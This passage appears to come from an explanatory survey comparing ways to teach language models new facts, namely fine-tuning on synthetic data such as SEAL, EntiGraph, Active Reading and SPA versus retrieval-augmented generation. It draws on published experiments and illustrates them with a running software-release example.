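As with ALAS, the obvious alternative is to put the source text in the prompt. The researchers chose SQuAD partly because Qwen2.5-7B can understand its passages when they are in the prompt. The main results do not include a score for the model with the passage in the prompt, but it would probably be well above 47%. In VentureBeat's *Beyond static AI*, Pari argues that some uses need more than recalling facts. A coding assistant, for example, might need to absorb a company's whole software framework. That is a reasonable case for changing the weights, but SQuAD does not test it, because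 most of its questions ask for a fact stated in the passage.

### Letting the model write the instructions

In SEAL, people write the instruction, such as "list implications", and the model learns to carry it out well. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write the instruction too. The model first produces a template, which describes the training data to write and sets the learning rate, the number of passes and other training settings. It then follows the template for each passage. The researchers used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, because earlier Qwen models often failed to write usable templates.

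In each round, the model wrote five templates and applied each one three times to 50 SQuAD passages, again giving 750 self-edits. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the templates and training texts that had worked best. In one version the model had no record of earlier attempts, while in the other it was given an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. The archive started with SEAL's human-written templates.

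| Method | Before training | Best score | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's "implications" template | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| SEAL's "rewrite" template | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| Model's own templates, no archive | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Model's own templates, with archive | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

These are closed-book scores on 200 other passages, and most have a margin of error of about 3 points. The model's own templates could beat a weak human template, but not the best one. The highest score in the study came from asking an untrained writer to rewrite the passage in a few different ways.

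The 4.4% score came from a template that set the learning rate too high and badly damaged the updated model. Two templates in the first training round had a similar flaw. They went into the archive as bad examples, and the model then moved to safer settings, so the archive helped it recover from failure.

It was less useful for finding new ideas. The two human-written templates remained the best in the archive throughout, and the model increasingly combined them into instructions to paraphrase the passage in several formats and then list implications. Its templates' average similarity in wording rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Cheong and colleagues think the training method causes this narrowing. If one template does slightly better than the rest, it fills much of the next training set, and the model then writes little else.

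Without the archive, the model ended up writing metaphors, if-then statements and paradoxes, which taught it few facts. For example, a sentence comparing a blank cell to an empty chair would not help anyone learn Gridleaf's default.

The results for the "rewrite" template also raise doubts about SEAL itself, because accuracy fell by almost 10 points over four rounds of training, whereas in the original study it rose by 6 points over two. However, Cheong and colleagues used a different model and grader, kept two winners per passage instead of one, and reused training settings that suited the older model. They also left the original passage out of the training data, and they suggest that including it may have kept SEAL's training stable. If so, the passage matters more than SEAL's own results suggest, even though training on it alone had almost no effect. The rewrites also contained less text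 as accuracy fell, so the model may have been leaving out facts needed to answer the questions.

### Choosing where to store a passage

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses forgetting. A SEAL-trained model writes the implications of each passage in advance, and the paper's system, SCoL, learns only where in the network to store them. The model reads a passage and lists up to ten of its own layers, the successive stages of calculation that text passes through. LoRA then changes only those layers.

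During training, the model works through a stream of 50 passages. It proposes ten sets of layers for each passage, and the system tries each set on a copy. Unlike SEAL, it keeps the best copy and continues from there, so the effects of the updates accumulate. The reward for an update is

accuracy on the current passage − λ × (average loss of accuracy on earlier passages)

where λ controls how much forgetting counts. An update that teaches the model about Gridleaf but makes it forget several earlier passages can therefore lose to one that teaches it slightly less.

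At the end of the stream, the researchers go back to the starting model and train it on pairs of better and worse choices, using identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of a fixed size. When they instead fine-tuned on the better choices, as SEAL does, the model soon began repeating a few lists of layers. Cheong and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in their templates.

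Wang and colleagues report that SCoL learned new passages and retained old ones better than fine-tuning on one passage after another, and that it also did better than training on all the passages together. Every method used the same implications, so the differences on SQuAD come from where the training took place, not from better text. But the prompting baseline on SQuAD received only the question, not the passage, so this part of the study compares ways of changing the weights and does not test them against retrieval.

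The layers that SCoL selected tended to have high Fisher information, which means small changes to their weights have a large effect on the model's predictions. This is a little surprising, since an older way to limit forgetting is to keep the most sensitive weights nearly fixed. SCoL may work well because it changes only a few influential layers.

A second version of SCoL needs no questions during training, which removes one of SEAL's main requirements. It rewards the model for giving the new text a higher probability without lowering the probability of earlier texts. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, it did better than summarizing the text or putting it in the prompt. But probability is a weaker sign of learning than correct answers, because training on the passage alone also makes the passage more probable, and in SEAL's experiment such training barely improved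 the answers.

### Learned writing and ALAS's fixed prompts

Generating training data with fixed prompts takes far fewer training runs than teaching a model to write it. ALAS, which uses fixed prompts, needs only one or two runs per round. Running SEAL's 750 trials through a paid fine-tuning service would be slow and probably expensive, so SEAL is better suited to small open-weight models.

ALAS's 90% and SEAL's 47% are not comparable, because the models and questions were different. SEAL's experiment is much better evidence, though, because people wrote its questions independently of the system, the test passages were separate from those used to train the model to write training data, and the results show what each kind of training data added.

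ALAS trains on question-answer pairs and removes questions that repeat a fact in other words. Before reinforcement learning, question-answer pairs did worst of the five kinds of self-edit, and rewrites did best. Adding a few rewrites of each source page might therefore improve ALAS without reinforcement learning, although a format that suits Qwen2.5-7B may not be the best one for GPT-4.1.

The two systems could also work together, with an agent like ALAS's finding the Gridleaf release note and a SEAL-trained model turning it into training data. The model could learn to do this beforehand from passages that already come with questions. But it would have to apply what it learned from Wikipedia articles to software documentation, and Pari told VentureBeat that the team had not yet tested whether SEAL can transfer to entirely new domains.

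## Experiments on what the training data must contain

A model can learn to recite a sentence word for word and still fail to use the fact in it, because the next-token loss only trains the model to predict each token of the training text from the tokens before it. Suppose an update loop trains a model on the sentence "Gridleaf 4 treats blank cells as missing". Training makes "missing" more likely after "Gridleaf 4 treats blank cells as". It doesn't directly train the model to answer "Which version of Gridleaf started treating blank cells as missing?", because there the model has to predict the version number after the words about blank cells.

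### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed how complete this failure can be. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about them. The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the test questions used new wordings.

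| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reverse direction even weakly. Performance did not improve with larger datasets, other model sizes, a question-and-answer format, or the addition of other facts in both orders.

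When the fact is in the prompt, though, a model can easily reverse it. This gives RAG an advantage, since one copy of the Gridleaf release note is enough to answer questions in either direction.

The same pattern seems to hold for facts from a model's original training. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

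Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forward and backward, keeping names intact in the reversed text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data and raised a small model's success rate on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%.

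*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training objectives and found that models could recall a fact in reverse only when training made them predict the entity that normally comes first. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. An update loop should therefore teach each direction separately. It can do this easily by writing a second question-answer pair whose answer is "Gridleaf 4".

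### Commercial fine-tuning services in 2024

A question can differ from the training pair in other ways too. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested several of these differences in *FineTuneBench*, using the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google then sold. They taught models four kinds of fact: news from September 2024, details about fictional people, changes to medical guidelines, and made-up new names for functions in a real code library. Each fact appeared as one question-answer pair, which the model saw up to 30 times. The table gives the results for OpenAI's models.

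| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, training questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| News, year changed to a future one | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Fictional people, training questions | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Fictional people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Fictional people, comparing two of them | 30% | 29% | 39% |
| Renamed functions, training questions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
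| Renamed functions, writing code | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| Medical guidelines, training questions | 96% | 60% | 72% |
| Medical guidelines, applied to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |

The models memorized most pairs almost perfectly, but often failed when the wording changed. After training, only GPT-4o was better at comparing two people ("Is Labigih heavier than Faqapi?"), and it gained just five points. The models also applied facts too widely. After learning that it was 103 degrees at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024, a model gave the same temperature for that date in 2030, when it should have declined to answer.

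Google's two Gemini models learned almost none of the new facts, even as memorized pairs. On the modified questions, the five models averaged 37% accuracy for new facts and 19% for changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that changing a fact is harder than adding one. That may be true, but the tests of changed facts were also harder, since they required working code or a decision about a patient rather than an answer to a reworded question.

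These models are now old, and the researchers used the services' default settings. The results still matter for ALAS, which used the same company's service and kept only one wording of each question. They show that a model can score high on its training pairs and low on anything else.

Using a single wording was probably part of the problem. In the 2025 paper *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, models first memorized 100 facts of each type and then trained on ordinary questions about some of them. They generalized better than models that only memorized, especially when the questions came in ten wordings instead of one.

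Newer tests check more carefully that the facts are new to the model. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) tested six small models on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets before any fine-tuning, and they answered only 3.8% to 6.0% correctly. A check like this would have exposed ALAS's problem with old Python features.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) has an even clearer cutoff because it uses Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters whose original training text all dates from before 1931. In the test, other language models turn documents into question-answer examples meant to teach Talkie 1,000 later facts, 100 from each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. Separate questions measure what Talkie retains from before 1931. This isolates the data-writing step of an update loop, although learning about the 2020s from a 1930 starting point is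 very different from catching up on five months of news.

### EntiGraph: writing about pairs of entities

Paraphrasing the source many times provides more than one wording, but Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) found in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that this soon stops helping much. Their alternative, EntiGraph, uses a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to write a new text about how the items in each pair or group of three are related. For Gridleaf, one text might connect `read` with blank cells, and another blank cells with column averages.

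The researchers started with 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. These contained 1.3 million tokens, which GPT-4 Turbo expanded into 455 million, about 350 times as many. The researchers used the expanded text for continued pretraining of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
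|---|---|
| Original model, closed-book | 39.49% |
| EntiGraph, closed-book | 56.22% |
| Original model with RAG | 60.35% |
| EntiGraph with RAG | 62.60% |

Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. EntiGraph added 16.73 points, about 80% of the 20.86 points that RAG added. Combining the two did best, but it beat RAG alone by only 2.25 points.

RAG's top eight passages included the right article for 99.63% of questions. GPT-4 scored 86.09% with the whole article in its prompt, so the small model's ability to understand the text probably limited RAG's score. EntiGraph came close to RAG with a weak model, and a stronger model might have widened the gap.

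Closed-book accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added a similar number of points. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a network of entities. Training on the source teaches only the links that it states directly. Each new text picks two entities at random and, if a chain of stated links connects them, teaches links from the starting entity to every other entity on the chain. After t such texts, the share of links that the model knows is roughly

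Acc(t) ≈ p + C · [1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of links stated in the source, and C is the further share that the new texts can eventually add. The links fall into groups, where μ(k) is the proportion of links in group k and aₖ is the chance that one new text teaches a given link in that group. Progress slows because the model first learns the links that appear on many chains and learns rarer ones much later.

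The formula also has a ceiling, because EntiGraph cannot supply a fact that does not follow from the documents, however much text it generates. If Gridleaf's documents state that version 4 marks blanks as missing and that averages skip missing values, EntiGraph can write out for the model that averages in version 4 skip blanks. The formula fits the measured curve well, but it has enough adjustable parameters to fit many smooth patterns.

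The training also helped with tasks other than multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked for longer summaries without giving the models the articles, a model trained on the raw text mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the main points with only a small increase in errors.

### Active Reading: letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph applies one strategy to every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, by Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), the model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as drawing a timeline, making an analogy or quizzing itself. It then applies each strategy separately to produce training data. In one version, the instructions also describe the kind of test that will follow.

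The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method and compared the results on two tests. SimpleWikiQA has obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench has questions about companies' financial reports.

| Training data | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
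| Question-answer pairs | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, no test described | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No training, right document in prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

In a check of 100 test questions, the question-answer pairs covered slightly more of the answers than the other methods did, so missing answers do not explain why they performed worse. Lin and colleagues think variety made the difference. Active Reading texts about the same document shared fewer word sequences with each other than the question-answer pairs did. This is a correlation, though, as the texts also differed in length and style.

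Active Reading matched the document-in-prompt score on Wikipedia facts but not on financial reports, where many questions require calculation or reasoning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial gap with RAG remains. They chose Wikipedia partly because models have already seen its articles several times during their original training. The Wikipedia result therefore shows that a model can learn to recall obscure facts that may have been in its original training data, which could be easier than learning facts from after its cutoff.

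### Mixing question-answer pairs with other text

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on QuALITY. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own training data, it learned more from question-answer pairs than from Active Reading, EntiGraph or paraphrases. Han and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from their answers, which included a short explanation. When they removed the explanation, accuracy was poor.

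They also found that a model learns different things from the two kinds of data. A model trained on documents about QuALITY's stories answered questions about those stories better when its training data also included question-answer pairs about medical records. The medical pairs contained nothing about the stories, so the model must have learned something general from them about recalling facts or answering questions. Pairs about the stories themselves helped more, because the model also learned facts from them.

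When a larger model wrote the training data, an equal mix of pairs and Active Reading documents gave 67.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for RAG. Accuracy rose to 68.2% when the larger model was told to focus each document on a particular question, which made the topics more varied. The full method beat RAG in five of six combinations of model and test, and adding RAG to the trained model improved every score further.

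This is one of the best results for training over retrieval, but the comparison slightly favors training. The RAG model had not been fine-tuned on any question-answer pairs, and in the medical experiment such fine-tuning helped even when the pairs were about something else. A fairer test would first fine-tune the RAG model on unrelated pairs.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, asked whether elaborate methods are necessary. SPA uses seven fixed prompts, which ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, challenging questions and answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The researchers applied these prompts repeatedly to the 200 SQuAD passages from SEAL's experiment to generate 120 million tokens, about 600,000 per passage.

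| Training data, 120 million tokens | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.6% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% |
| SPA | 91.3% |

With the passage in its prompt, the same model scored 91.4%. Training can therefore work as well as supplying the passage for simple factual questions, but only with thousands of times as much text as the source. At that scale, the format of the text matters less than the earlier experiments suggest. SEAL is the exception, because its training made the model's writing less varied, and extra text soon became repetitive.

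Format matters more with less data. At 22 million tokens, the seven prompts together scored 87.7%, while the best single prompt scored 85.5% and the worst 79.0%. No set of prompts was perfect, as a selection that did slightly better on SQuAD did slightly worse on QuALITY.

### Adding the skill of using new facts

More varied data is one way to help a model use what it has learned. Another is to train that ability separately, as Tang, Wang and Zhang propose in *Knowledge is Not Enough* (ACL 2026). They argue that supervised fine-tuning changes the facts a model holds without reliably improving its ability to use them.

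In one example, a user wants to download an Instagram post from a private account. The fine-tuned model has learned the documentation, so it calls the right software tool from memory. But it has not learned how to handle errors, and when the tool returns one, the model starts calling tools that do not exist.

Reinforcement learning can teach such skills, but repeating it for every update would be slow. Their method, Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST), does it once. The researchers fine-tune a model on a set of source documents, then use reinforcement learning to train it to answer questions or complete tasks based on them. Subtracting the weights before reinforcement learning from the weights after it gives a "skill vector":

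v = Θ(source, after RL) − Θ(source, after SFT)

To teach the model new documents, they use ordinary fine-tuning and then add the vector:

Θ(final) = Θ(new documents, after SFT) + λv

They set λ, which controls the vector's strength, to 1. For Gridleaf, a developer could create the vector from older software documentation and add it after fine-tuning on the version 4 release note.

| Task | Fine-tuning only | With the skill vector |
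|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one passage at a time | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| SQuAD, 200 passages | 50.6% | 58.7% |
| SQuAD, 2,067 passages | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| LooGLE, questions about long documents | 30.1% | 38.1% |
| ToolBench, using software tools from memory | 21.9% | 32.2% |

The ToolBench result is the most persuasive. The vector came from tools related to movies, yet it improved success in all 20 other categories.

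Tang, Wang and Zhang's explanation for the transfer is that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions, so one change need not undo the other. Unrelated changes to millions of weights are usually close to perpendicular anyway, but the researchers also found that the changes from two separate fine-tuning runs were clearly correlated. This makes their explanation more plausible, though the ToolBench scores are better evidence that the skill transfers.

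On ten LooGLE documents, adding the vector after fine-tuning gave 44.6%, while adding it before gave 36.5%. Reinforcement learning on the new documents themselves gave 46.2%, but took 91 minutes per document on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

For recalling facts, better data may make the vector unnecessary. SPA reached 91.3% on the 200 SQuAD passages without it, using the same base model. Using a tool after an error is a different problem, and more restatements of the documentation might not solve it. Even with the vector, the model failed about two-thirds of the ToolBench tasks. All the experiments used versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

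### New facts and hallucination

Training on new facts can also make a model worse at answering questions about old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked it each question 170 times, using different prompts and some random variation, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

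The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, its accuracy on separate test questions peaked. By then it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, which had done little harm. As it learned the rest, its other answers got worse. Across the runs, test accuracy in percent was approximately

36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned, and U is the same for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

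When the model knew none of the training facts beforehand, its accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data, so learning where a place is located, for example, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

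Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early, removing the unknown facts, or replacing their answers with "I don't know" limits the damage. These methods help when the aim is to teach a model a style or task, but they don't suit an update loop, because each one stops the model from learning most of the new facts.

"I don't know" answers can also reduce the number of correct answers. In a half-known, half-unknown dataset, they raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them all. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

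*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers an explanation that is more useful for updating, attributing much of the damage to interference between similar things. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It did not make such mistakes when the invented names did not resemble a city's, such as "Loc_fcfb42", even after learning many new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes earlier evidence that newly learned answers become more likely in unrelated contexts.

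The 2026 study avoided this kind of harm with self-distillation, which penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities during training. The model learned new facts and kept its existing ones. Freezing some of the weights also protected old facts, but it stopped the model from learning new ones.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) trains models on real housing laws that they previously got wrong, then counts how many facts the training corrected and how many it made the models get wrong. Its modified fine-tuning had a better balance of corrections to new errors than ordinary fine-tuning. However, some of its corrections came from better guesses about laws that were not in the training data. An update loop can detect this by testing similar facts that it has deliberately left out of training.

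### Question-answer pairs for a release note

For the change in Gridleaf, an update loop could start with four kinds of pair:

- **The fact itself:** "What does `read` do with blank cells by default in Gridleaf 4?" "It marks them as missing."
- **The reverse:** "Which version of Gridleaf first marked blank cells as missing by default?" "Version 4."
- **A consequence:** "In Gridleaf 4, what is the average of a column containing 10, a blank and 20?" "15, because the blank is missing and only the two numbers count."
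- **The limit of the change:** "What did `read` do with blank cells by default in Gridleaf 3?" "It filled them with zero."

The evidence is strongest for stating facts in both directions and in several wordings, so a filter like ALAS's should remove only questions with near-identical wording. The loop should also add explanations, case studies or other short documents to the question-answer pairs. The best mix will vary with the model and subject, so a loop should compare a few mixes on a small sample before generating millions of tokens.

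Answers should include a brief reason where there is one, as in the example about averages. The training text should also name the library, version and source document. In early experiments, Han and colleagues found that leaving out details such as a story's title or a company's name lowered accuracy. Naming the source helps the model connect the fact to the right subject, though it does not create a reliable citation.

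Pairs about the limits of a change are a reasonable remedy for the Dodger Stadium error, although FineTuneBench did not test them as one. They matter for software because many users will still have version 3. The loop should also include questions about similar libraries that have not changed, since the Bergadena result suggests errors would appear there.

Before training, the loop should test the original model on each question several times to find out which facts are new to it. It can then mix in questions that the model sometimes gets right. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, training on such questions gave the best overall accuracy, and accuracy barely fell over 50 passes. Nobody has established the right proportion of these questions for an update, so the loop should save a checkpoint after each pass and compare how many new facts the model has learned with how many old ones it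 has lost.

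## Direct comparisons on questions about events after the cutoff

An early comparison strongly favored retrieval. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested Mistral-7B on 910 questions about current events. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 87.5% with RAG, but only to 50.4% after continued pretraining, or 58.8% when the training text included paraphrases. Every question had a matching passage in the searchable text, which made retrieval easier. The study also compared RAG only with training on plain text, not with SFT on question-answer pairs.

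Two studies from 2026 rank the methods differently. In one, supervised fine-tuning beat RAG by 13 to 16 percentage points. In the other, RAG beat fine-tuning on every kind of question about recent events but did worse on questions about earlier events.

### Multiple-choice questions about 2024

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, all with cutoffs before 2024. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of 2024 events in the United States and split them into 200-token passages. They then used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to generate two questions each per passage, for a total of more than 10,000 four-option questions.

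A multi-hop question requires the model to combine two or more facts. For example, if a passage included the facts that Gridleaf 4 came out in September and that it treats blanks as missing, a question might be "How does the September release treat blanks?"

For RAG, an embedding search retrieved 20 passages, and a second model chose the best four. The prompt contained those four passages, three worked examples and the question. The table shows accuracy on the questions about 2024.

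| Model | Original | Continued pretraining | RAG | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the original models knew very little about these events. SFT's lead over RAG is large and consistent, but the models probably learned less about 2024 than that lead implies.

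One reason is that the training and test questions came from the same passages. The researchers used DeepSeek's questions for training and GPT-4's for testing. A 200-token passage is only about 150 words long and contains few facts, so the two sets of questions must often have covered the same ones. This overlap is fair, because an update loop is supposed to teach the facts that users will ask about. But the SFT model had already been trained on questions about every tested passage, while the RAG model had to find the right passage among all the others.

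SFT also changed how the model answered. Yang and colleagues added a classification head, an extra layer that scores each option, and trained it along with LoRA matrices. The SFT model therefore never had to write an answer, and its training could teach it to pick the most likely option on any subject. The RAG model used the original model's weights, without this training, and chose the letter (A, B, C or D) it gave the highest probability.

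The same study contains evidence that practice with multiple-choice questions matters a lot. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each. Averaged over seven subjects, Mistral-7B scored about 35% originally, 61% with RAG and 80% after SFT. These facts were not recent, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the answers during their original training. Yet SFT added 45 points and beat RAG by 19, a bigger lead than on the 2024 events. Much of SFT's 54-point gain on those events may therefore also come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions. Testing the model on events left out of training would show how much.

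The RAG model seems to have made poor use of the text in its prompt. With RAG, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 scored 8 points higher than the plain version, although instruction tuning gave it no knowledge of 2024. Fine-tuning the RAG model to answer questions from supplied passages would probably have narrowed SFT's lead further.

Continued pretraining added only 4 to 7 points, which fits the earlier finding that training on raw documents does little. But the gain may also have been small because the training left out much of the text. The researchers cut the articles into 1,000-token chunks for this training, but their general settings limit each training text to 300 tokens. If that limit applied, the models were trained on well under half of the articles' text.

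### Facts that change several times

The events in that test happened once, but many facts that users ask about, such as who runs a company, change repeatedly. A user may want the current answer, an earlier one or the whole sequence. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tests this with 513 dated facts extracted from Wikipedia, covering January 2024 to October 2025. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an object and a date, as in "World's richest person, held by, Jeff Bezos, March 5, 2024". Most subjects have three to seven facts.

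Language models drafted most of the questions, and people checked them. There are five kinds:

- **One date** (513 questions): who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025?
- **Several dates** (218): who held that position at any point during 2024?
- **Several sources** (59): which company's rising share price cost Elon Musk the position on September 10, 2025?
- **Historical** (111): who was the world's richest person in March 2014?
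- **Commonsense** (817): multiple-choice questions from an older test, as a check on general ability.

In every test except the commonsense one, the model has to write an answer that matches the reference exactly. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose cutoff is December 2023. WISE is a knowledge-editing method designed for repeated edits. ReAct RAG lets the model search up to three times, basing each search on what it has found so far. Chronos is the researchers' own retrieval system.

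| Method | One date | Several dates | Several sources | Historical | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| ROME | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 44.9% |
| MEMIT | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 25.2% | 42.6% |
| WISE | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| LoRA | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| RAG | 80.3% | 39.9% | 17.0% | 10.8% | 45.4% |
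| ReAct RAG | 64.5% | 47.3% | 32.2% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| Chronos | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 50.5% | 50.6% |

The three knowledge-editing methods answered no more single-date questions correctly than the original model did, and ROME and MEMIT also damaged its knowledge of earlier facts. Editing replaces one answer with another, but this test requires the model to keep several answers and match each to its date. When Liu and colleagues asked the model edited with WISE for the world's richest person on five dates in 2024, it answered "Elon Musk" every time, which was right for only two of them.

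LoRA did far better on single dates. It answered 365 of the 513 questions correctly, second to RAG with 412 and well ahead of the best editing method with 57. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe LoRA as only slightly better than editing.

On the 218 questions that cover several dates, however, LoRA answered 9 correctly and RAG answered 87. A model can learn that Bernard Arnault held the position on January 28 and Jeff Bezos on March 5 without learning to list everyone who held it that year. RAG puts the separate facts together in the prompt, so the model only has to read them.

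RAG still failed on most of these questions, probably in part because it retrieved only four facts at a time. The position changed hands often enough in 2024 to produce five dated facts, and Bezos appears in only one of them. If the search misses that fact, the list in the answer is incomplete and counts as wrong.

The scores for several sources are less certain, since there are only 59 questions. RAG's lead over LoRA there is four questions.

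### What LoRA learned from

Liu and colleagues do not state what text they used to train the LoRA model. In their appendix, they give the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the added matrices. They also say there that the best checkpoint came after five passes through the data, but not how they judged which was best. The project's code repository, *Chronos*, has scripts for the original model, RAG and ReAct RAG, but none for LoRA.

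This gap makes the 71.2% and the 4.1% hard to interpret. The researchers wrote each single-date question from one dated fact. If the training data also consisted of one short statement per fact, the single-date test closely resembled the training data, while the several-date test required something the model hadn't been trained to do. If the training data included the test questions themselves, the 71.2% would measure memorization, and would be a fairly low score for it. Either way, the LoRA row shows the result of one training run, not how well a model would do after training on the varied questions, explanations and case studies that worked best in controlled experiments.

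Other work supports the idea that the training method is part of the problem. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, trained Qwen3-4B on documents new to it, including wiki pages created after its cutoff. After SFT on question-answer pairs, the model could recall facts when a question resembled its training data, but often failed when a question was worded differently or required combining facts.

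Hou and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning. In their method, the model answers each question several times, and the system compares the reward for each answer with the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. This doesn't work for a completely new fact, because every attempt fails and earns the same reward, so every A is zero. The researchers therefore add the correct answer to the group. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a group of seven failed attempts and the added answer has an average reward of 1/8. A, the reward minus the average, is then 7/8 for the correct answer and −1/8 for each failure. Once the model gets the question right every time, every A is zero again and no longer makes the correct answer more likely.

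This method did about as well as SFT on single facts and much better on questions that combined facts or required inference. Some of the gain may come from the new stage's questions rather than the reinforcement learning, because those questions covered whole documents, while the SFT pairs came from single sentences. Hou and colleagues did not test RAG, so it is unclear whether such training could match RAG's 39.9% on questions like Liu and colleagues'.

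### How recent facts spoiled old questions

RAG's worst result was on historical questions, which covered things the model already knew. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.9% of the 111 questions correctly by itself and only 10.8% with RAG. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, also did worse with RAG, falling from 61.3% to 9.9%.

This happened because the searchable store held only facts from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt told the model to answer using only the retrieved facts. When a question asked for the world's richest person in March 2014, the search still returned the four closest matches, which could only be about recent holders such as Musk and Arnault. The right answer, Bill Gates, was not in the store, and the prompt ruled out answering from memory. Similarly, a system that stores only the Gridleaf 4 release note could tell a user that version 2 treats blanks as missing.

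These scores are therefore weak evidence about retrieval systems that keep old documents or let the model use its own knowledge. A single instruction can matter a lot, as the ReAct results show. The ReAct prompt tells the model to answer commonsense questions without searching if they don't involve dates, and the model's commonsense score did not fall. The prompt makes no such exception for questions about earlier years, and on those ReAct scored lowest of all the methods.

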